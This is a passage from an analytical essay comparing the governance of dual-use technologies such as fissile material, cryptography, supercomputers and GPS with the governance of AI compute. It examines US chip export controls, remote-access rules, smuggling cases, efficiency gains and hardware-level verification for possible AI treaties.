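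Clinton had promised in 1996 to end selective availability by 2006, and did so at midnight on 1 May 2000. His *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000) cited the benefits to transport, science and business, and threat assessments that found the change would have minimal impact on national security. The military had also shown that it could deny GPS signals in a particular region. Regional denial, which can involve jamming the civilian signal around a battlefield, affects everyone in that area, whereas selective availability affected civilians everywhere.

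Selective availability lasted about ten years. When it ended, the United States still had a chokepoint because it controlled every GPS satellite, but its attempt to use that control to keep accurate positions from adversaries had failed. In 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the feature. Russia, the European Union and China now have their own global navigation systems, so degrading GPS today would also push many users to a competitor.

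### Speed and altitude limits in receivers

The United States also restricted what GPS receivers could do. For years its export rules classed a receiver as a munition if it was designed to work above 60,000 feet (about 18 kilometres) and at 1,000 knots (about 515 metres per second) or faster. To keep their products off the munitions list, manufacturers programmed civilian receivers to stop reporting a position beyond these limits.

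Speed and altitude limits built into receivers came much closer to separating uses than selective availability did, because a receiver can measure its own speed and altitude. An airliner flies at about half the speed limit. A ballistic missile with a range of 300 kilometres reaches about 1,700 metres per second and climbs far above the altitude limit of 18 kilometres. The limits can therefore block guidance for such a missile without affecting drivers, sailors or airline pilots.

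The limits sometimes block harmless uses. Some receivers shut down when they exceed either limit, so they stop working on research balloons, which drift slowly at an altitude of around 30 kilometres. Satellite builders need receivers without the limits and have to get them under licence.

The larger weakness is that many weapons stay within the limits. A cruise missile can fly low at about the speed of an airliner, and an attack drone can be slower than a car. An engineer can also build a receiver without the limits, because the civilian signal's format is public.

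## What the historical cases show about scarcity and generality

Governments have controlled fissile material, which is scarce and has few uses, much better than cryptography, which anyone can copy and use for any message. The other three technologies fit this pattern less well. Traffic law works even though cars are common. The United States owned every GPS satellite but still couldn't keep its adversaries from getting accurate positions.

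| | Fissile material | Motor vehicles | Cryptography | Supercomputers | Satellite navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scarce input** | Enriched uranium, separated plutonium | None | None | The machines, until the 1990s | The satellites |
| **Range of uses** | Narrow | Narrow | Broad | Broad | Broad |
| **Can others see the use?** | Only inspectors on site | Mostly, from the roadside | No | Partly, with guards and records on site | No |
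| **Can they identify the user?** | Yes | Usually | Sometimes, from other evidence | Yes, while there were few machines | No |
| **Harm from one misuse** | A nuclear explosion | Usually a few deaths, at worst dozens | Usually hides another crime | Helps to design weapons | Helps to guide weapons |
| **Use governed separately from safety?** | Mostly | Yes | Yes since 2000, but without control of access | For a time | No for the signal, partly for receivers |

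In all five cases, engineers could make the technology work safely without knowing who would use it. The comparison therefore can't settle the system-safety objection that AI engineers need to know the context of use. The cases differ in whether authorities could enforce rules on use and, where they couldn't, in how much harm people had to tolerate.

### Detection and disclosure

Vaynman and Volpe explain the success or failure of arms control by two properties of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. They judge this by whether the military and civilian versions differ in appearance, development, or deployment, and by how long it takes to convert a civilian version to military use. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. They judge this by how many tasks it performs and how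 little it costs to adopt. Integration is similar to generality, but a technology with only one purpose can still be highly integrated, as ball bearings are because nearly every machine contains some.

Each property creates a different problem for a treaty. If military and civilian uses look alike, governments need a lot of information to detect cheating, which is the detection problem. If the technology is widely used, inspectors checking one weapon also learn about other things, which is the disclosure problem. Suppose two states agree to ban armed drones and inspect each other's civilian drone factories. The inspectors could also learn how many drones of every kind the other side could build in a war, and the design of a commercially valuable power system.

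The two properties give four combinations:

| | Few uses (low integration) | Many uses (high integration) |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses easy to tell apart** | Neither problem is serious: 2 episodes, including long-range rockets since 1970 | Disclosure problem: 16 episodes, including warships and aircraft |
| **Uses hard to tell apart** | Detection problem: 6 episodes, including nuclear technology and chemical weapons | Both problems: 5 episodes, including motor vehicles, drones and cyber weapons |

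The numbers come from Vaynman and Volpe's data on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some technologies moved from one box to another as they developed, so the data cover 29 episodes.

Governments can often work around one of the two problems when the other is absent. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships without any inspections, because a battleship's heavy guns and armour made it easy to recognise. When the United States and the Soviet Union banned their medium-range missiles in 1987, they accepted very intrusive inspections, but only for a set period. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of both problems a "dead zone", because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating would also reveal too much. Of the five episodes in the dead zone, only one produced a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

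Nuclear technology avoids the dead zone because it has few uses. Inspectors need close access to tell a fuel plant from a weapons plant, but that access reveals little about anything else. Even an Iranian lawmaker who linked inspections to sabotage was worried only about nuclear facilities. Inspectors can keep count of items that are scarce, and governments are more willing to allow this when the technology has few uses.

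Vaynman and Volpe put motor vehicles in the dead zone because of "technicals", ordinary pickup trucks with a heavy weapon mounted on the back. British forces put machine guns on Ford Model Ts in the First World War, and many armed groups now use the Toyota HiLux. Without its gun, a technical looks like any other pickup truck. Cars also have many military and civilian uses, so inspections would reveal a great deal.

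No treaty has limited ordinary motor vehicles, and Vaynman and Volpe count this as strong support for their theory. The support seems weaker than that, since their entry on motor vehicles mentions no attempt to negotiate such a treaty. Perhaps governments never wanted one.

### Policing citizens and inspecting rivals

Traffic law succeeds with the same vehicles because a traffic officer only has to find out whether a pickup is speeding, while an arms inspector would have to find out whether it belongs to a farmer or a militia. A radar gun can measure the truck's speed whoever owns it. Distinguishability therefore depends on the rule as well as the technology, and a government can sometimes make a technology easier to govern by choosing a rule whose violations are easy to detect.

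The police can also stop a car without the driver's consent, while rival states have to consent to each other's inspections. Looking inside a car also doesn't give military secrets to an enemy.

After the First World War, the Allies had something like police powers over Germany. The Treaty of Versailles restricted German arms production, and Vaynman and Volpe describe how Allied inspectors tried to separate arms-making machines from general ones in a country with 7,000 factories. Many machines could do both, and Rhein-Metall made artillery under the cover of railway work. The inspectors had to keep making surprise visits. Germany had lost the war and couldn't refuse inspections to protect its secrets, but the Allies' power didn't make the machines easier to tell apart.

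### Cryptography, supercomputers and AI

Vaynman and Volpe cover only weapons and the platforms that carry them, so their 24 technologies don't include cryptography, components such as semiconductors, or production tools such as supercomputers. In a quick assessment, they judged semiconductors, supercomputers and GPS all to be highly integrated, with uses that are hard to tell apart. Adding these would have put more technologies without treaties in the dead zone and made the theory look stronger. They left them out partly to avoid this, since states had little to gain from jointly limiting such technologies.

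Vaynman and Volpe also write that nobody seriously considered international agreements to limit these excluded technologies. This overlooks the agreement between the United States and Japan on supercomputer exports, even though they count other export-control groups, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, as a form of arms control. The supercomputer agreement worked for some years, although the technology had the properties of the dead zone. Sellers can refuse a sale without the buyer's consent, so a chokepoint lets governments avoid much of the bargaining that the theory describes, as long as buyers can't go elsewhere.

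Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. Military AI will probably look like civilian AI from the outside, and any sign of its purpose will lie deep in the software. Armed forces and companies will also use AI for so many things that governments won't want foreigners to examine it. This forecast is about treaties on military AI, so it doesn't directly apply to a government regulating companies on its own territory. It also assumes that inspectors would have to look inside the software rather than, say, at the chips used to train it.

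Vaynman and Volpe advise putting less effort into limiting such technologies and more into governing what states do with them. For example, if a rule banned destroying satellites, other countries could see a breach without inspecting anyone's spacecraft. They admit that this approach lets states respond only after the damage is done. Traffic law has the same drawback, which would matter far more for an AI system that could help someone start an epidemic.

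### Gatekeepers

Governments often ask private companies to guard a chokepoint for them. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, analysed laws that penalise people for failing to withhold their cooperation from wrongdoers. His own subject was mainly financial crime, where an accountant or lawyer may be able to stop a client's fraud by refusing to work on it. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes the four conditions that Kraakman set for such laws:

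- Practicable penalties can't deter some serious misconduct.
- Private gatekeepers don't have enough incentive of their own to prevent it.
- They can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
- The law can get them to detect it at reasonable cost.

The last two conditions explain several of the historical failures. Netscape could weaken the browser it exported, but a criminal could get strong encryption elsewhere for free. Supercomputer makers had fewer competitors, so a buyer they refused was less likely to find another supplier. But from 1996 they had to work out which Chinese buyers had military connections, and they often couldn't. The few companies that could build a reprocessing plant came much closer to meeting both conditions, because the buyer had few alternatives and the plant was hard to mistake for anything else.

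Kraakman also distinguished between bouncers, who turn people away on simple grounds, and chaperones, who know their clients well enough to watch and influence what they do. The ban on selling supercomputers to Iran made exporters into bouncers. The Cold War guards who checked what a foreign supercomputer had been running were chaperones. Bouncers need few resources but can apply only simple tests such as nationality, whereas chaperones can judge how a supercomputer is used. There were enough chaperones only while there were few supercomputers.

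A law can also discourage the checking it depends on. Zittrain describes two American cases about defamatory messages on early online services. In 1991 a court treated CompuServe like a bookshop, which isn't expected to read everything it sells, and found it not liable. In 1995 another court held Prodigy to the stricter standard for publishers because it had tried to screen out objectionable messages. That court acknowledged that Prodigy might avoid liability in future by screening less.

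Even a gatekeeper willing to enforce rules can become irrelevant if users no longer need its service. The file-sharing company Grokster lost a copyright case in the US Supreme Court in 2005, but Zittrain notes that the ruling had no practical effect on the spread of such software. Newer programs connected users directly, so there was often no central service to shut down. He expected regulators to ask software developers to keep the power to change or disable their programs after users have them.

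Kraakman treated harm to innocent third parties as a drawback of gatekeeping, and this harm can be large when a gatekeeper serves everyone. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, argues that Kraakman's definition of a gatekeeper is too narrow for the internet because it concentrates on preventing misconduct. Search engines and internet providers also control what law-abiding people can read and say, so she wants to judge them by their effect on those people's rights. Her objection applies to other chokepoints too, because whoever can shut out criminals can usually shut out other people.

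### General tools and removable features

Using a chokepoint can also prevent inventions. In *The Generative Internet*, Zittrain (2006) calls a technology "generative" if large and varied groups of people can use it to produce changes that nobody planned. How generative a technology is depends on how much effort it saves, how many tasks it can adapt to, how easily people can master it, and how easily they can get it. Paper does well on all four, while aeroplanes do badly on most. Cars are in the middle for ease of access, partly because they are expensive and because a government can take away a driving licence and enforce the ban cheaply.

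Personal computers are highly generative because their owners can install almost any program. That also makes it hard to enforce a rule through one program. Microsoft's media player, for example, enforced copyright restrictions in the files it played, but it would also play a copy from which someone had removed them. If Microsoft had closed that gap, users could have installed a different player. The Fortify program similarly undermined the restrictions in Netscape's browser.

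Manufacturers can keep control of a device that stays connected to them. In January 2001, the satellite-television company DirecTV sent a signal that detected hacked receivers and disabled their access cards. Zittrain thought that automatic updates and programs run on a provider's servers would bring this control to general-purpose computing. Google, for example, let outside programmers build new services on its maps but could withdraw its permission at any time. Zittrain feared that governments would use such controls to remove unwelcome features, and that amateurs would invent less as a result.

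The Internet Governance Project's *Zittrain's Future of the Internet Reviewed* (2008) objects that a technology's generativity results from politics, economics and history rather than from engineers' design. If so, generativity can't explain why some technologies are hard to govern, because it depends partly on how people govern them. This is a good objection for the personal computer, which companies could have sold with much tighter restrictions. It is weaker for ciphers, because no political change would enable a cipher to distinguish a criminal's message from anyone else's.

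*The Coming War on General Computation* (Doctorow, 2011), a talk to a congress of hackers, explains that legislators might misjudge computers because it is natural to assume that a computer can lose one program the way a car can lose one feature. Every bank robber's getaway car has wheels, but nobody asks for a wheel that works for everyone except robbers, because a wheel is too simple. A car is complex enough that a legislature could ban hands-free phones in cars and they would still be cars.

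According to Doctorow, nobody knows how to build a computer that runs every program except the forbidden ones. Forbidden and permitted programs use the same simple instructions, so removing those instructions would break both. A list of banned programs fails because a programmer can write the same program differently. A filter that judged programs by their behaviour would also make mistakes, since no general method can determine what every possible program will do. Companies instead sell a full computer with extra software that stops its owner from running unapproved programs, which Doctorow calls a computer with spyware. Radios have the same problem. Regulators used to assume that a radio's properties were fixed in the factory, but new software can turn some modern radios from baby monitors into air-traffic transmitters.

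The argument is correct about computers but proves less about regulation. A games console is a computer restricted in this way, and most owners never get around the restrictions. That is enough to reduce the copying of games, but not enough when one determined person could do enormous damage.

The example of the phone also makes cars look easier to control than they are. A manufacturer can leave out the phone, but it can't build a car that won't drive away from a bank robbery, because the robber needs exactly what every other driver needs. Some general technologies can be designed to block a particular use. GPS receivers, for example, can have speed and altitude limits that keep them from working in ballistic missiles. Whether a technology can block a forbidden use depends less on how many uses it has than on whether the forbidden use needs something that the others don't.

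### Whether scarcity or narrow use is necessary

Governing use separately from safety requires neither a chokepoint nor a narrow range of uses. Motor vehicles have no chokepoint, yet traffic law governs how people drive them. Supercomputers could run almost any program, but Western governments restricted their use for years, while there were few machines and only a handful of makers.

Neither a chokepoint nor a narrow range of uses is enough to make a technology's use governable. The GPS satellites gave the American military a complete chokepoint, but the military couldn't see who was receiving the signal. Hypersonic vehicles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, have few uses, but no treaty limits them. Vaynman and Volpe think other factors made a treaty unattractive. Even both conditions together don't guarantee success, since North Korea built a nuclear bomb despite them.

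In the successful cases, authorities could also observe a sign of misuse, such as missing plutonium or a car's speed, and they had some power over the person or state responsible. An encrypted message gives them no such sign. A chokepoint helps because it gives authorities a place to look and something to withhold, and a narrow range of uses helps because fewer innocent activities look like misuse.

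### Few cases and political will

This explanation fits the five cases, but that is a weak test because the cases were already known. The comparative table has as many possible causes as technologies, so several other explanations would fit equally well. The cases are also unrepresentative because governments tried hard to control all five technologies. A technology that was easy to govern, or that nobody tried to govern, would have left fewer disputes to study.

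Vaynman and Volpe's data are broader but include only eleven episodes of the kind most relevant to AI, those involving technologies whose uses are hard to tell apart. Three of the six episodes with few uses produced an agreement, compared with one of the five in the dead zone. If the four agreements were distributed at random among the eleven episodes, the dead zone would have one or none about 35% of the time. Agreements were much more common where military uses were easy to recognise, so the data support the importance of distinguishability better than that of integration. Vaynman and Volpe also judged each technology themselves, although they published their criteria.

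The archival evidence is more persuasive, because it follows the same two governments as the technology changed. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on ballistic missiles. Space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on missile limits. Better spy satellites helped too, but American intelligence analysts specifically noted the growing differences between missiles and space rockets.

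Satellites changed in the opposite direction. The superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967 without any inspections, because early satellites were simple enough to identify. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons began in 1978 and made little progress, partly because the Soviets wanted to include the American Space Shuttle. Bad relations alone can't explain the failure, because the same governments signed another treaty limiting missiles in June 1979. But one or both sides may simply have wanted anti-satellite weapons more than a ban.

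Political will is the hardest influence to separate from the technology. The superpowers spent decades pressing other countries not to build nuclear weapons, whereas no government has made a comparable effort over supercomputers or ciphers. But political will depends partly on how many people a restriction would hurt. Limits on enrichment inconvenience a few power companies. Limits on encryption and GPS affected millions of ordinary users and the companies that wanted to sell to them, and the American government eventually dropped most of those limits. When a technology has many uses, opposition from users and sellers can therefore defeat a control that is technically possible.

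## AI chips

Chips are the part of AI that most resembles fissile material. They are physical objects, only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, and a leading AI developer needs tens of thousands of them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) made the first full case for governing AI through compute, based on four properties of the hardware.

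Large concentrations of AI chips are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Chips are also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can cut off other users, and a chip that is busy with one calculation can't do another. They are quantifiable, since an inspector can count them and look up how fast each one works. Finally, few companies supply them. Nvidia designs over 90% of the graphics processors in data centres. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the market for making advanced chips to other companies' designs, and TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

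AI chips are also easy to separate from ordinary ones. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. A rule can cover them without affecting laptops and phones, whereas the supercomputer thresholds of the 1990s soon applied to office computers.

Sastry and colleagues expect governments to also regulate how people use AI. But they doubt that rules on use can prevent the worst harms, because running one copy of a model may take only a few dozen chips, and regulators can't find every copy. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in one place for months, which a government can notice before the model exists.

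### An atomic energy agency for AI

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes institutions for AI modelled on those of nuclear control. Belfield argues that the supply chain for AI chips is even more concentrated than the one for fissile material. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

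His plan starts with national rules. Companies would tell their government about the largest training runs in advance, and might later need approval for them, as they do for a rocket launch. Auditors would get anonymised usage reports from the biggest data centres, and inspectors might check that nobody had tampered with the chips. An International AI Agency would then monitor these national systems. Like the IAEA, it would also promote research and share the benefits of the technology.

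A Secure Chips Agreement would serve the same purpose for AI chips as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does for nuclear technology. Countries without a certified system of regulation could not import the most advanced chips, so every country that wanted them would have a reason to join. The agreement would begin with a registry that gives each chip its own identity number, then add random audits. Eventually, manufacturers would build checks into the chips.

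All this could take a long time. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, point out that the first American proposals for international control of nuclear material came in 1946, the speech that started serious talks came seven years later, and the IAEA's statute took effect four years after that. They doubt that governments have that long with AI.

### How chips differ from uranium

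Training a model is like enriching uranium in that making the product takes much more effort than using it. In this comparison, the chips correspond to the centrifuges and the finished model corresponds to the enriched uranium. That makes the comparison less encouraging, because controls on the supply of centrifuges weakened within a few decades, while inspectors did better by counting the uranium and plutonium.

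Copies of a finished model are much harder to count than chips. If someone removes eight kilograms of plutonium from a store, the next measurement should show a shortfall, at least in a plant that measures accurately, but copying a model's weights leaves the original file in place. Chip inspectors could account for every chip in a data centre and still not know how many people had a model trained there.

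Uranium has to be physically present to be useful, whereas a customer can rent a chip on another continent and use it remotely. Even if a country keeps every restricted chip out of China, Chinese companies can still use those chips unless the country also regulates rentals.

Factories make millions of AI chips, far more than the number of machines that computer makers in the 1990s thought they could track. But a handful of stolen chips is much less dangerous than a handful of plutonium, because nobody can train a leading model with so few chips. Chips also go out of date in a few years, while plutonium stays usable for thousands, so chip customers have to keep returning to the supplier.

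The largest difference between AI chips and highly enriched uranium is in how people use them. The uranium has few civilian uses, but the chips run translation software, search engines and drug research. Sastry and colleagues collect companies' estimates from around 2020 that 60–90% of machine-learning computation went to running models rather than training them. The same thousand chips could train a model to forecast storms this month and another to find security holes next month.

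A rule about chips can limit which companies get them and how many each one gets, but it can't control what they are used for. A company that obtains its chips lawfully can still use them to do harm.

### American controls since 2022

The United States began restricting exports of AI chips on 7 October 2022. The first rule covered advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs American export controls, describes the rule in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

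At first the rule restricted a chip only if it was fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers the H800, which did arithmetic about as fast as the H100 but had slower connections. In October 2023 BIS closed this gap and kept the licence requirement for the whole of China. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* summarises the changes. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the 2023 rule also requires a licence for a Chinese company's subsidiary wherever it is, and BIS confirmed this in May 2026.

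The most ambitious version was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with countries sorted into tiers, and put the weights of some models under export control. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*). That month, after protests from industry and American allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

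In January 2026 the US government loosened its controls on chip exports to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, officials would consider exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case instead of normally refusing them. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that the administration put a 25% tariff on these chips, and criticises American policy as too erratic for allies to plan around. No government sells weapons-grade uranium to a rival, so Washington evidently considers these chips less dangerous than uranium.

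### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could lawfully rent chips that it could not import. BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and repeated this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that data centres in other countries could therefore serve customers who could not have received the hardware itself.

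The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's purpose as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. China is one of more than twenty such countries. Data centres that already served these customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

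The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. The commerce secretary judged that these five countries carry a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The same rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule.

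The new restriction covers serving a certain kind of customer, although lawyers call it an end-use control. A Chinese company modelling proteins therefore needs the same licence as one designing weapons. But an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests videos or products, depends on purpose. A data centre that relies on the exception needs to know what its customer is running, the kind of knowledge computer exporters lacked in the 1990s.

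### What the threshold allows

Compute counts as "significant" above a total processing performance of 12,000,000. For one chip, this figure is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance is

990 × 16 = 15,840.

Each H100 counts for 15,840 towards the threshold of 12,000,000, so a data centre can provide up to 757 of them to Chinese customers without crossing it. These chips would use only about a megawatt of power before cooling, which would make them much harder to spot than a leading developer's data centre.

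The next table shows how long 757 H100s would take to train models of different sizes. It assumes they achieve 30% of their maximum speed, the figure Sastry and colleagues use.

| Training run | Operations | Time on 757 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | 2 × 10²¹ | 2.5 hours |
| AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures | Under 10²³ | Under 5.2 days |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 years |
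| A run five times the size of GPT-4's | 10²⁶ | 14 years |

The threshold therefore seriously hinders the training of the largest models but has little effect on specialised ones. This makes it less useful for preventing biological weapons, since some of the relevant models are small. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, addressed this by requiring reports on models trained on biological sequences at 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the level for other models.

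The rule adds up the chips in "linked" data centres that share work over a network, so operators can't avoid it just by splitting chips among buildings. But a Chinese company that rented 757 H100s from each of several unconnected providers might stay under the limit at each one.

### Smuggling and diversion

Some restricted chips reach China anyway. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Prosecutors alleged that others in the smuggling network had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company.

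Larger cases remain unproven. Johnson writes that American policymakers are scrutinising Megaspeed, a Chinese company that reportedly made deals worth $12 billion for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts the total much higher, at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If that figure covers only the servers, it is equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s.

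The gap between the court case and the estimate shows how much less closely chips are tracked than nuclear material under safeguards. The IAEA could say to a tenth of a kilogram how much highly enriched uranium Iran had before the bombing in 2025. No agency keeps a comparable record of chips, so nobody can calculate how many are unaccounted for. Congress has been considering a Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised places.

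Prices suggest that the controls still have some effect. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports a black-market price of $2.8 million for a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips. It also says that supply is running short through both of China's routes to Nvidia hardware, renting abroad and buying permitted models. By then, Nvidia had told its overseas partners to keep at least 51% of their business non-Chinese. The November rule has also cost the industry money. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion in delayed or cancelled cloud business.

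### Doing more with fewer chips

Even a perfectly enforced limit on chips weakens as developers learn to use them more efficiently. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that, as algorithms improve, reaching a given level of performance takes fewer operations each year. If the number halves annually, and 757 H100s would initially take 2.8 years to train a model as good as GPT-4, then three years later the same chips could train one in about four months.

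Sastry and colleagues reply that the best models will still need more compute every year, so chip controls can keep affecting whoever wants to lead. That is a good answer if the goal is to keep China behind the United States, but it doesn't help much if the fear is that someone will use AI to make a pathogen, because a dangerous ability stays dangerous after the leading companies have built better models.

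Chatham House goes further and calls the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint outdated. Its main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a highly competitive model at a far lower price than its American rivals. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model took 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours, excluding earlier experiments. The same run would take about five months on 757 H100s. V3 scored higher than the original GPT-4 on common tests.

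The example shows how quickly efficiency can undermine a threshold. It is weaker evidence that chip controls don't work, because the first American rule allowed Nvidia to sell the H800. Chatham House itself accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power.

Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it reason at length before it replies. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Long reasoning makes a limit on training compute less useful, because a model can gain abilities without a new training run of the size that regulators look for. It may also make a limit on chips more useful, because reasoning at length for many users takes a lot of hardware.

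A developer might also spread one training run over many places. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues considered it technically infeasible to train a large model on scattered gaming chips. But they warned that if data centres needed to exchange less data during training, a developer could use several small sites instead of one conspicuous one.

#### OpenAI's loss curve

Recent data from OpenAI suggest that the relationship between chips and capability may be changing fast. In November 2026 the company published the pretraining loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, and the loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these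 losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

Whether this is bad news for chip controls depends on the cause. A fixed limit on compute will go out of date sooner if OpenAI found much better algorithms, but compute matters as much as ever if it just used many more chips. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues for a mixture of the two. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of saved-up research at once. If so, part of the jump was delayed progress, and the same rate is less likely to continue. The data come from one company and one collection of code, so they can't settle the question.

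OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that each company agree not to go below a certain loss until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Unlike a count of chips, such a limit would automatically account for better algorithms. Writing for the AI company Anthropic, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but sees drawbacks. Loss doesn't depend on the second stage of training, in which a model learns to solve science problems and write code. A limit on loss also requires outsiders to trust the company's figures, since they can't measure a model's loss from a satellite or an electricity meter.

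### Checking what chips have done

A treaty on AI training would need a way to tell what chips have been computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 hardware mechanisms for monitoring and enforcement and rates how close each is to working.

The mechanisms most ready for use rely on records that cloud companies already keep for billing, such as the type of chip and the hours of use. Software can also recognise AI training from patterns in power use and network traffic. In one set of tests, it was right 95% of the time across ten kinds of model. But those tests took place in cooperating data centres, and nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who disguise their work. Electricity meter readings can reveal a large computing site, but on their own they aren't enough to tell whether it is training AI or running a climate simulation.

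Stronger assurance would have to be built into the chip. In one design, manufacturers would spread up to 10,000 security blocks across each chip, and each block would deduct completed work from a licensed allowance. Each block would need under 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. In another design, a separate processor in a tamper-proof case would monitor everything that entered or left the chip. H100s already have counters that record how much work the chip does, but engineers designed the counters to find faults, and an owner could interfere with them.

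No working prototype of this kind of metering exists. By one estimate in Ansari's survey, leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop it and another four years to get it into enough chips. By then, other countries may be able to make advanced chips without the companies that dominate the market today. Bernabei and colleagues thought in 2024 that the main obstacle to compute governance was political rather than technological. That may be right for rules within one country, but technology is also an obstacle to a treaty between rivals, which would most need the mechanisms that are least developed.

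Ansari thinks it would be enough for tampering with the hardware to leave traces, as it does with the IAEA's seals, even if the hardware didn't prevent it. Belfield describes a simpler check, in which an auditor sends puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor learns nothing about the calculation.

### Monitoring and spying

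Better technology might not make such a treaty easier to agree on. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size. To check a run, inspectors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. From the answers, they would also learn how quickly the other country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do secret government work. This is the disclosure problem that Vaynman and Volpe describe, and it is worse for data centres than for enrichment plants because the same chips may serve a bank and an intelligence agency on the same day.

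Daley challenges the usual hope that sensors and automated analysis will let inspectors see more while intruding less, because the analysis that finds a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking reports. A series of figures on total chip use, for example, might reveal how often a company runs experiments, especially when combined with satellite pictures and job advertisements. A government also has to consider what future AI systems might infer from data it hands over today. It may therefore release less, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying and more insistent on further access.

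Daley wants monitoring systems to be "filterable", meaning that the inspected country could confirm only the evidence of compliance had left the building. He admits that nobody knows whether this is possible against a hostile state. He also does not think engineers can decide how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither country based its number on seismology, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

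The risk of spying is a much weaker objection when a government inspects data centres on its own territory, although companies would still worry about leaks.

The timing of detection matters more for models than for uranium. Even diverted plutonium metal takes at least a week to become a bomb component. Daley points out that finding a forbidden training run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning.

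## AI model weights

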